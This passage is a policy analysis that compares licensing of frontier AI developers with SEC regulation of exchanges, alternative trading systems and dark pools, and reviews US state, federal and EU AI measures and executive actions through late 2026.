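# Licensing frontier AI developers: what exempt trading venues teach about thresholds and loopholes

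## Trading-venue licences, frontier AI licences and how far they compare

A frontier AI licence would be a government permission that a company must have before it could lawfully train, release or sell access to one of the most capable AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls this "approval regulation" and names Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, among the idea's supporters. Both spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate.

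A licence for frontier AI developers needs a rule about who must hold it, and that rule will leave some developers exempt. Stock markets offer a long record of how such exemptions work in practice. A company needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to run a US stock exchange. Other ways of trading the same shares are exempt from that requirement, and off-exchange trading now makes up about half of US share volume, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026).

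### One share order, several places to trade

Suppose a pension fund sends a broker-dealer an order to sell 500,000 shares of a listed company at about $50 each. A broker makes a business of trading securities on behalf of customers, according to the federal statute reproduced by Justia. A dealer buys and sells with its own money. The two names are combined because many firms do both. Broker-dealers register with the SEC, and those that deal with the public also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes conduct rules for brokers and punishes breaches.

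A sale this large pushes the price down before the fund has finished selling. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, studied orders from 961 institutions and describe how brokers usually handle this problem. The fund's "parent" order goes to a broker's algorithm, which splits it into a long series of small "child" orders and spreads them across venues and over time. Splitting only partly solves the problem. They found that placing a child order moved prices against the fund even when nobody traded with it, so it matters a good deal where the algorithm sends each one.

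One destination is an exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. An exchange publishes the prices and quantities at which people are offering to buy and sell, and matches buyers with sellers. FINRA's *Can You Swim in a Dark Pool?* illustrates the drawback with an order of exactly this size. The fund would probably have to sell in a series of smaller trades, and the price could fall as other traders noticed a large seller. An exchange is also a regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Trading Systems*, it must watch for fraud and manipulation, admit members without discrimination, charge reasonable fees and consider the public interest. It can punish members who break its rules.

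The broker could instead use an alternative trading system (ATS), which matches many buyers with many sellers, as an exchange does. US law requires anyone who meets the legal definition of an exchange to register as one unless exempt. An ATS meets that definition but is exempt if it complies with a set of rules called Regulation ATS, which include a duty to register as a broker-dealer (SEC, 2023). This is a conditional exemption, which lasts only while the holder meets its conditions. The text of Regulation ATS in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, also limits what an ATS may do. Unlike an exchange, an ATS cannot discipline subscribers except by excluding them, and it cannot set rules for their conduct elsewhere.

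A dark pool is typically an ATS that hides its orders until they trade. Say the best public prices are $49.98 to buy and $50.02 to sell, and another fund in the pool wants 300,000 shares. The pool can match the two at $50.00, and the wider market learns of the sale only afterwards. The seller risks finding no suitable buyer in the pool that day. The pool also free-rides to some extent, since it takes its prices from the exchanges and contributes nothing to them until the trade is over. A 2005 SEC rule generally stops exchanges, ATSs and large dealers from trading at worse than the best public price. The SEC proposed abolishing the rule in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026).

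That leaves 200,000 shares. The broker can offer them to a dealer, which buys them with its own money and takes the risk of reselling them. This is over-the-counter (OTC) trading, in which the seller deals with a firm rather than with many other investors. FINRA's *Where Do Stocks Trade?* describes two current forms of it for listed shares. On a single-dealer platform, the firm that runs the platform is the other party to every trade. A wholesaler executes orders from other brokers. *The Cost of Exposing Large Institutional Orders to Electronic Liquidity Providers* reports that pieces of large orders sent to electronic dealers traded more cheaply individually, but the whole order cost more. The evidence suggests that the dealers quickly worked out that the pieces belonged to a much bigger order.

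### What an AI licence would attach to

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, the developer runs it on enormous quantities of data and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Laws usually define a frontier model by a training compute threshold, and the figure of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, recurs in AI legislation. Laws use compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained.

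Once training ends, the developer's own staff can use the model to write code or do research. For some models, this internal use may be the only use. The developer may then sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to the model and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Or the developer may publish the weights. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

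A licence could apply at several of these points. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers licensing training, the release of weights and API access, and compares this with nuclear power, where a company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) weighs a licence for deployment against a licence for development. Deployment licensing looks more like the licensing of other high-risk activities. But someone can steal or leak a model before its developer deploys it. Developers also use models internally and show them to paid testers well before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment. The paper therefore suggests adding a development licence, with conditions that could include security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

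### Licence, registration, notification and liability

A licence is permission that a firm must obtain before it starts, and that the regulator can refuse or withdraw. US law calls the process for national securities exchanges "registration", but it is a form of licensing because the SEC can refuse it. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X National Exchange, a new venue that planned to trade almost round the clock. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) notes that 24X still had to file a further rule change and get it approved before it could open its extra session.

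Registration in the ordinary sense only puts a name on a list. If the pension fund sells its whole $25 million block in a day, it exceeds the $20 million level at which the SEC treats an investor as a "large trader". It must then identify itself on Form 13H, but the SEC does not judge whether it is fit to trade. The SEC issues an identification number, which the fund gives to its brokers so that investigators can later pick out its trades.

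Notification means telling the regulator about an event before it happens. Under Regulation ATS, the operator of a system for trading corporate bonds must file a report with the SEC at least 20 days before opening and at least 20 days before any material change. The notice period gives the SEC time to review the report, but the operator does not need a reply to go ahead.

Liability applies after the act, as in a case the Congressional Research Service recounts, in which two traders manipulated share prices over two days in January 1997. One entered a small order to sell below the best public price, which lowered the public quote, and the other bought at the lower price. The first trader then cancelled the order and placed a small order to buy above the market, and the partner sold at the higher quote. They needed no one's permission to place these orders. The SEC brought its case in June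 1998, and the pair gave up $662.50 in profits.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) arranges some of these tools as a sequence for AI. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. In time they might need approval, as operators already do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Under notification, a run goes ahead unless the government finds both a reason and a legal power to stop it. A licence requirement holds the run until the regulator is satisfied, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays safe developers as well as risky ones.

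### The boundary problem

Every licence places burdens on its holder. An exchange must pay for surveillance, give access on equal terms and submit its rules to the SEC. An AI developer would pay for testing and security, and would face delay and possible refusal. The law must also define who needs a licence, often with a coverage threshold, a measured quantity above which the rule applies. A firm near the threshold can compare being licensed with staying below it, and choose between them.

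In share trading, choosing between an exchange and an ATS is easy because both handle the same shares. An AI developer's options are less straightforward. It might train a slightly smaller model, keep a powerful one for internal use if the licence covers only release, or train its model in another country. Each option removes the licensing duty but leaves some of the risk in place. The movement of activity from a regulated form to an exempt or less regulated one is called migration.

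Not all migration is evasion. The pension fund used a dark pool to avoid moving the price, and would have wanted to even if exchange regulation cost nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Dark Pools in Equity Trading* (2014) reports that supporters credit dark pools with lowering trading costs and making large blocks easier to trade. A developer may publish weights because outside researchers want them, or keep a model in-house because serving it to the public would cost too much. To a regulator, these choices can look identical to evasion. But closing an exemption does more damage when people have good reasons to use it, so motive should affect the choice of remedy even where it does not change the risk.

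### Where the comparison weakens

A trading venue that is exempt from exchange rules is still regulated under other rules. The operator of an ATS must be a registered broker-dealer and a FINRA member, keep records, admit inspectors and obey the laws against fraud and manipulation. FINRA notes that trading outside both exchanges and ATSs must still take place at a registered broker-dealer. Depending on the law, an AI developer that doesn't need a licence may have no AI-specific duties and answer only to general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence. This difference is probably the most important limit on the analogy. If share markets have coped with trading moving to more lightly regulated venues, that is only weak evidence about what would happen if AI development moved beyond the reach of any AI-specific rules.

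Regulators can also see where trading has gone. Exchanges, ATSs and dealers all report their trades in listed shares, which appear on a public feed called the consolidated tape. Regulators can follow an order from its origin through each routing step to execution or cancellation using a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The database no longer collects customers' names, so investigators must ask brokers for them. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from the exchanges and FINRA, with firms still reporting substantially the same data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

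A training run has no counterparty and no public record like the tape that reports trades. A cloud company or an electricity supplier may have records that suggest a run took place, but unless a law requires developers to report it, the government may not learn of a model until its launch, and may never learn of one used only internally. Legislators could narrow this gap without a licence by requiring developers to notify the government of large runs.

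Released model weights are harder to regulate than a trading venue. If an ATS breaks its conditions, the SEC can act against it, and its customers can send their orders elsewhere the next day. A developer that sells access only through an API can likewise switch a model off. Once the weights are published or stolen, however, copies sit on machines the developer does not control, and withdrawing its licence would stop its next model but not those copies. Securities rules often rely on a recapture trigger, which returns exempt activity to fuller regulation once it grows past a set size. This works for a trading venue because it grows over months and can still be regulated when it reaches the threshold. An open-weight model might reach the threshold only after its weights are released, when it is too late to control them.

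The harms from trading venues and frontier AI differ in kind and size. The main worry about dark pools is that they weaken price discovery, in which open buying and selling reveals what a share is worth. If too much trading is hidden, public prices become less accurate and investors generally lose a little. Exempt venues might also do sharper damage. The Congressional Research Service warned in 1999 that an ATS breaking down in a market crash could cast doubt on its customers' solvency and spread panic. Still, these harms are mostly financial. Courts can order some of the money repaid, and researchers can measure a problem while it is small.

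Advocates of AI licensing worry more about a model that helps a user build a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. The likelihood of such harm is disputed and, unlike trading costs, can't be estimated from a series of past cases. The kind of harm also affects what a regulator should count. The share of volume that has left the exchanges is a reasonable first measure of the harm to public prices, because that harm builds up trade by trade. With AI, one exempt model could do most of the damage, even if every other developer held a licence.

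## Who current AI laws and bills cover, and who they leave out

No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The existing laws require developers above a certain size to publish safety plans, notify a regulator or report accidents. In September 2023, a few months after Altman's testimony, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Their proposal did not become law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 only required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

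The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026. None of the eight creates a true licence for developers, though the Sanders–Casar bill and the Senate draft could lead to one.

| Measure | Legal form and status | Coverage threshold | Who or what falls outside | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reporting; in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Smaller models; firms below the revenue line need no published safety plan | None |
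| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reporting; takes effect January 2027 | Same figures as California | As in California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, safety frameworks and incident reporting; enacted | Frontier models | Less powerful models | None among its main provisions |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Notification and continuing safety duties; in force | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the European Commission can add other models | Military and national-security uses; models still in research | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a refusal |
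| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure, registration and audits for developers, licences for outside verifiers; not enacted | More than 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers set by revenue and spending | Smaller models; firms with little revenue escape the higher tiers | Temporary emergency orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Ban, plus a pause until a new agency has rules; not enacted | Capability at or above human level across many tasks | AI that is neither "advanced" nor superintelligent | Outright prohibition |
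| Senate draft | Duty of care; no published text | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Less capable models | Government could block a release, subject to court challenge |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access before release; framework unpublished | Classified test of cyber capability | Any developer that declines to take part | None under the order itself |

### Disclosure laws in the states and the EU

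California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but the state cannot hold back a release.

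New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to such a power because it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was still not a licence, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and been held accountable later. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

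Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a free-market think tank, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weaker one against a licence whose conditions a regulator can update. A company that writes its own published safety plan also decides how strict the plan is.

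The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

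A developer can release a model in the EU without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can later ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. A developer that publishes a model's weights is excused from some paperwork, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier. Internal use is a bigger gap. The Act mainly regulates models placed on the market, so a developer that kept a powerful model for its own research might escape the tier.

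### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

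A "frontier developer" is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a report on the model's intended uses and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control over a model, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

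A "large frontier developer" has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. It must register, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also send Commerce a summary of the risks from its internal use, normally every three months. It may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty for doing so is $10,000 a day.

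This registration duty is more like the Form 13H that a large share trader files than an application to run an exchange. It applies before the activity, as a licence does, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill does not allow Commerce to reject it on the ground that a model is dangerous.

A "very large frontier developer" is a company that, over the same 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that judges whether the company's safety measures are adequate. The IVO can see unredacted records and must report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.

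The bill does create a true licence, but for the verifiers. An organisation that wants to act as an IVO must apply to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its testing methods are adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, new technology makes those methods obsolete. An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified proves not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

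An IVO can recommend fixes, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. The developer must reply to the recommendations in writing within 14 days. The bill penalises a developer that denies the IVO access or fails to reply, but its list of violations does not include rejecting a recommended fix. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

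The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power covers all three tiers and does not depend on a referral. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding that the model poses a "present or impending" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The burden of proof is therefore on the government, whereas a licence would put it on the developer.

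### Developers that the FRONTIER Act would miss

Suppose a research company has spent $3 billion in three years training models above 10^26 operations, keeps them all in-house and has sold nothing. The large tier requires both revenue and spending, so this company stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. It would have to report critical incidents and obey an emergency order, but would not need a safety plan, audit or registration. It also would not have to file model reports, because it has released no models. California's revenue test leaves a similar gap. The gap is narrower for subsidiaries, since both measures count affiliates' revenue.

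The two tests also give different results for companies that do sell their models. A firm with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, but not in California. The opposite would be true of a firm with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years.

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, and publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new report. The Under Secretary of Commerce may raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which would shrink its coverage, but may not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

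The bill also aims to override some state AI laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting, but they could keep general laws and child-protection rules. The auditing clause also covers requirements for "certification" or "other approval" before training or release, so it would probably prevent states from creating their own frontier licences.

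States' power over models just below the federal threshold is less clear. The override clause protects AI developers of any size, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, meaning those above 10^26 operations. A court could read this definition as leaving smaller models to the states. If it read the clause more broadly, a developer just below the threshold would face neither federal nor state rules on catastrophic risk.

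### A ban and a power to block

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the most capable AI systems. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that wording might already cover some existing models. The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level of performance, and AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty" and an individual up to 20 years in prison.

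A ban differs from a licence because there is no permission to apply for. But Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. If the agency then required developers to pass a review before training or releasing a model, that would be a broad licence, but it would not be a licence if the agency only monitored models and ordered developers to remove dangerous capabilities. The bill leaves that choice largely to the agency.

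The Senate draft is harder to classify because it is unpublished. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report whose sources included two Senate aides. The draft would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to try to prevent catastrophic risks when they design their products. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws.

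Three senators were leading the talks: Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing. The law would work as a licence if a developer had to wait for test results and the government could then refuse the release. If the government could only step in against a model it already considered unsafe, its power would be closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

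### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

While Congress debated these bills, the executive branch began to influence releases without a new statute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to create a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and work with officials to choose those partners. A draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*.

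The order assigned the National Security Agency and two civilian agencies to build a classified benchmark for deciding which models are covered. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that earlier federal policy relied on compute thresholds. A company could check its own models against those thresholds by calculating their training compute, but it cannot run the classified test itself.

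On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Reddy reports in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not do this reliably and withdrew both models. The government then let Mythos return for a small group of approved cyber defenders. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, to partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

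The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, thinks the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. It also fears favouritism, since a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. Reddy puts more weight on incentives. Early access is valuable, the government helps decide who receives it, and a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. Reddy also considers whether developers might ignore a scheme nobody can enforce, but finds this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

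The administration says the framework is voluntary and creates no licence. Under section 3(c) of the order, that section cannot be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order presents early access as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, and requires safeguards for developers' confidential information. The Congressional Research Service also reads the order as stopping short of formal licensing. In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI itself described a request rather than a command.

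Both sides are partly right about the law. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's conduct "a stark contradiction" of section 3(c), but the clause limits only what that section of the order can authorise. It doesn't limit the government's existing powers, including export controls, which usually require a government licence before someone sends a product abroad or, in many cases, shares it with a foreign national. The action against Anthropic was therefore much like a licence requirement, but for foreign access to two models. The centre also concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

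The GPT-5.6 episode is better evidence for the critics. OpenAI wanted an open launch, delayed it at the government's request, and went ahead once officials were satisfied. For that one model, the effect was much like a licence. But no known rule prohibited OpenAI from launching anyway, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had. Both June episodes also came before the framework was final, so they show how the administration was willing to act but not how the finished framework works.

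An administration official said in August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.)

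Secrecy makes the practice worse than a formal licence in some ways. A dark pool operator can read Regulation ATS to learn which conditions it must meet, but a developer outside the administration's circle cannot read the AI framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had seen it while open-source developers were mostly left out, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted it published. Keeping the test questions secret may be justified, since a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. That reason does not extend to the rules on who is covered, how long a review takes and how to appeal.

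The FRONTIER Act would settle part of this dispute by making the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken for that reason. An administration could still restrict a model for a different reason, so whether the bill would have prevented the June export controls depends on the reason the government gave for them.

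### What the midterm elections changed

Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. They take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire with the current Congress, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill would have to reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act had made little visible progress by the autumn. In late August one House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pushing for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Thune and Cruz will lose the majority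 posts that gave them control over the Senate draft's progress, so Democrats will decide whether to continue with it.

The three state laws are now less likely to be overridden by Congress. Republicans had planned to override state AI rules, but Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, judges that the Democrats' victory upended those plans. A Democratic bill might still override some state rules in return for stronger federal ones. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects such a trade in the first months of 2027. Hashim expects it to limit the states more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act would, and to require testing and approval of the most powerful models. Mandatory approval would make the law a true licensing system for developers.

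This is a forecast made the morning after the election, and it depends heavily on the president. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that Trump keeps the veto. Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Hashim argues that Trump might sign a strong bill after such a defeat, particularly if AI companies soften their opposition, but admits that the president's response is uncertain.

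## Defining the activity that needs a licence

If Congress requires approval for the most powerful AI models, it will have to say which activity needs approval. The choices include training a model, releasing it, using it in-house and being a large AI developer. Congress faced a similar choice with stock exchanges in 1934, and regulators and courts have argued about the wording it chose ever since.

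### The 1934 definition and the dealers outside it

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines an exchange as any organisation or group that runs a market for "bringing together purchasers and sellers", or that does the usual work of a stock exchange "as that term is generally understood". The first phrase describes a function and would fit any technology, while the second depends on what people expect an exchange to look like. Much of the later argument was about whether the second phrase limits the first.

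The definition left out the over-the-counter market, where customers trade with a dealer instead of having their offers matched with each other's, so these dealers did not need an exchange licence. Congress regulated them separately through the Maloney Act of 1938, which let them form associations that register with the SEC, write conduct rules and discipline their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the forerunner of FINRA, registered the following year.

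Nasdaq blurred this division. The NASD launched it in 1971 as an electronic system that displayed competing dealers' prices. By 1998, when the SEC proposed to redefine exchanges in *Regulation of Exchanges and Alternative Trading Systems*, Nasdaq was plainly operating as an exchange. It gathered many dealers' offers on one screen and made the dealers post firm prices for both buying and selling. The proposal nevertheless exempted any system run by a registered dealers' association.

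Nasdaq applied to become an exchange in March 2001, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2006). The SEC approved the application in January 2006, 35 years after Nasdaq opened, but set conditions Nasdaq had to meet before it could operate as an exchange. It was only the third exchange to register in more than 30 years (SEC, *Approval of NASDAQ Stock Market LLC Exchange Application*, 2006). Instinet, a competitor, had objected that the change could "eliminate entirely the over-the-counter market" in major US shares.

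### Instinet, Delta and the no-action letters

Instinet's electronic network let banks, insurers and mutual funds trade with one another anonymously and without brokers, as the SEC Historical Society describes. That sounds like the definition's "bringing together purchasers and sellers". But in August 1986 the SEC's staff sent Instinet a no-action letter, a statement that the staff will not recommend enforcement against a firm for operating as it has described. The staff had already sent seven such letters for other automated systems, according to a letter from the SEC (1986) to a congressional lawyer.

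The legal question reached court in a dispute over a system for trading options on US government securities. It was run by RMJ, a broker, Delta, a clearing house, and a Security Pacific bank. An institution gave its offer to RMJ, which posted it on the system's screens. When another institution accepted, Delta acted as intermediary and guaranteed the trade, so neither institution learned who the other was. In their no-action letter, the SEC's staff warned that the system might have to register if it developed a continuous two-sided market, standardised more of its contract terms or came under its participants' control. Chicago's two big futures exchanges, which sold competing products, sued the SEC.

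The first ruling, *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Easterbrook, 1989), dismissed the challenge to the letter because courts cannot normally review a decision not to prosecute. It also set aside Delta's registration as a clearing house because the SEC had never decided whether the system was an exchange. Easterbrook called the system "neither fish nor fowl" and left the SEC free to decide either way, provided it gave reasons.

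The SEC replied in 1990 with a narrow reading of "exchange" that excluded the Delta system. To be an exchange, a system had to be designed to centralise trading and supply regular or continuous quotations, so that traders could reasonably expect to deal at the quoted prices.

A federal appeals court accepted this reading by two votes to one in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Writing for the majority, Posner (1991) admitted that the system "differs only in degree and detail from an exchange". But it had no trading floor and no specialists, the exchange traders who use their own money to steady prices when orders are scarce. Posner also made the practical point that registration would have forced the three companies to give up their system, because the law required members to control their exchange. He saw little to gain from that, because regulators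 already supervised all three companies.

Judge Joel Flaum dissented, arguing that bringing buyers and sellers together was enough to make a system an exchange. His definition excluded OTC dealers, because they stand between buyers and sellers instead of bringing them together. Flaum added that the 1934 Act lets the SEC exempt exchanges with little trading, which would be pointless if low-volume systems were not exchanges. The system's users were sophisticated institutions that might not need protection, but their trading could move prices in the underlying government securities and so affect the public.

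Later events supported Flaum's view. The 1990 reading described the features that kept trading liquid on exchanges of the time, and a designer could build a market without them. By 1998 the SEC itself called the result an "anomaly", since it regulated the small Arizona Stock Exchange as an exchange and the much larger Instinet as a broker-dealer. The number of alternative systems had grown from a few in 1991 to more than 40, too many for the staff to review one letter at a time.

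### Rule 3b-16, element by element

Rule 3b-16, which the SEC adopted in December 1998, defines an exchange by what a system does. Under the SEC's final *Regulation of Exchanges and Alternative Trading Systems*, a group runs an exchange if it both brings together the orders of multiple buyers and sellers and uses "established, non-discretionary methods" by which those orders interact and the traders agree terms. The SEC's April proposal, which was worded slightly differently, gives examples of each requirement.

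Orders are firm offers to buy or sell. To meet the definition, a system must have several buyers and several sellers for the same security, so a single-dealer platform doesn't qualify. CP Direct, where companies sold their own short-term debt, didn't qualify either, because each instrument had only one seller.

Methods are non-discretionary if fixed rules, known to the users, determine how orders trade. For example, a program might rank orders by price and then by time of arrival. A broker who uses judgement to pair customers' orders is doing ordinary brokerage. AutEx, an electronic bulletin board on which brokers advertised shares they wanted to trade, also fell outside the definition. It did not require firm prices or rank the offers, and its users completed their trades elsewhere.

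The operator can supply these methods through a trading facility or through rules, and it still meets the definition if it hires other companies to run parts of the system. The SEC said the three Delta companies would together have been an exchange under its proposed test, although it had concluded in 1990 that they were not.

Three exclusions protect ordinary brokers and dealers. They cover systems that only route orders elsewhere, systems on which customers trade against a single dealer's quotes, and systems that a single market maker uses to display and trade against its own quotes and its customers' orders.

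The SEC could define exchanges broadly because Congress had given it wide power in 1996 to grant exemptions. Until then, a system classed as an exchange took on almost the full set of exchange duties, and the SEC could excuse only low-volume venues. It had read the definition narrowly partly to avoid overburdening new systems. Under the new power, it could exempt any ATS that met the conditions of Regulation ATS. An AI regulator could face the same pressure to read its coverage rules narrowly if it had to apply every licence duty to every covered developer.

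### The 2022 proposal and its critics

Rule 3b-16 still applied only to platforms where traders meet through firm orders. On many newer platforms, an investor instead asks several dealers for a price and then negotiates, without first committing to trade. The SEC proposed to cover such platforms in January 2022, as its *Supplemental Information and Reopening of Comment Period for Amendments Regarding the Definition* (2023) explains.

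The proposal would have replaced "orders" with "trading interest", which included non-binding messages that named a security and at least one of three details: a quantity, a price, or whether the sender wanted to buy or sell. It would also have dropped the word "multiple" and added "communication protocols" to the methods that could make a system an exchange. A communication protocol is a set structure for messages between traders, such as a standard form for requesting a quote.

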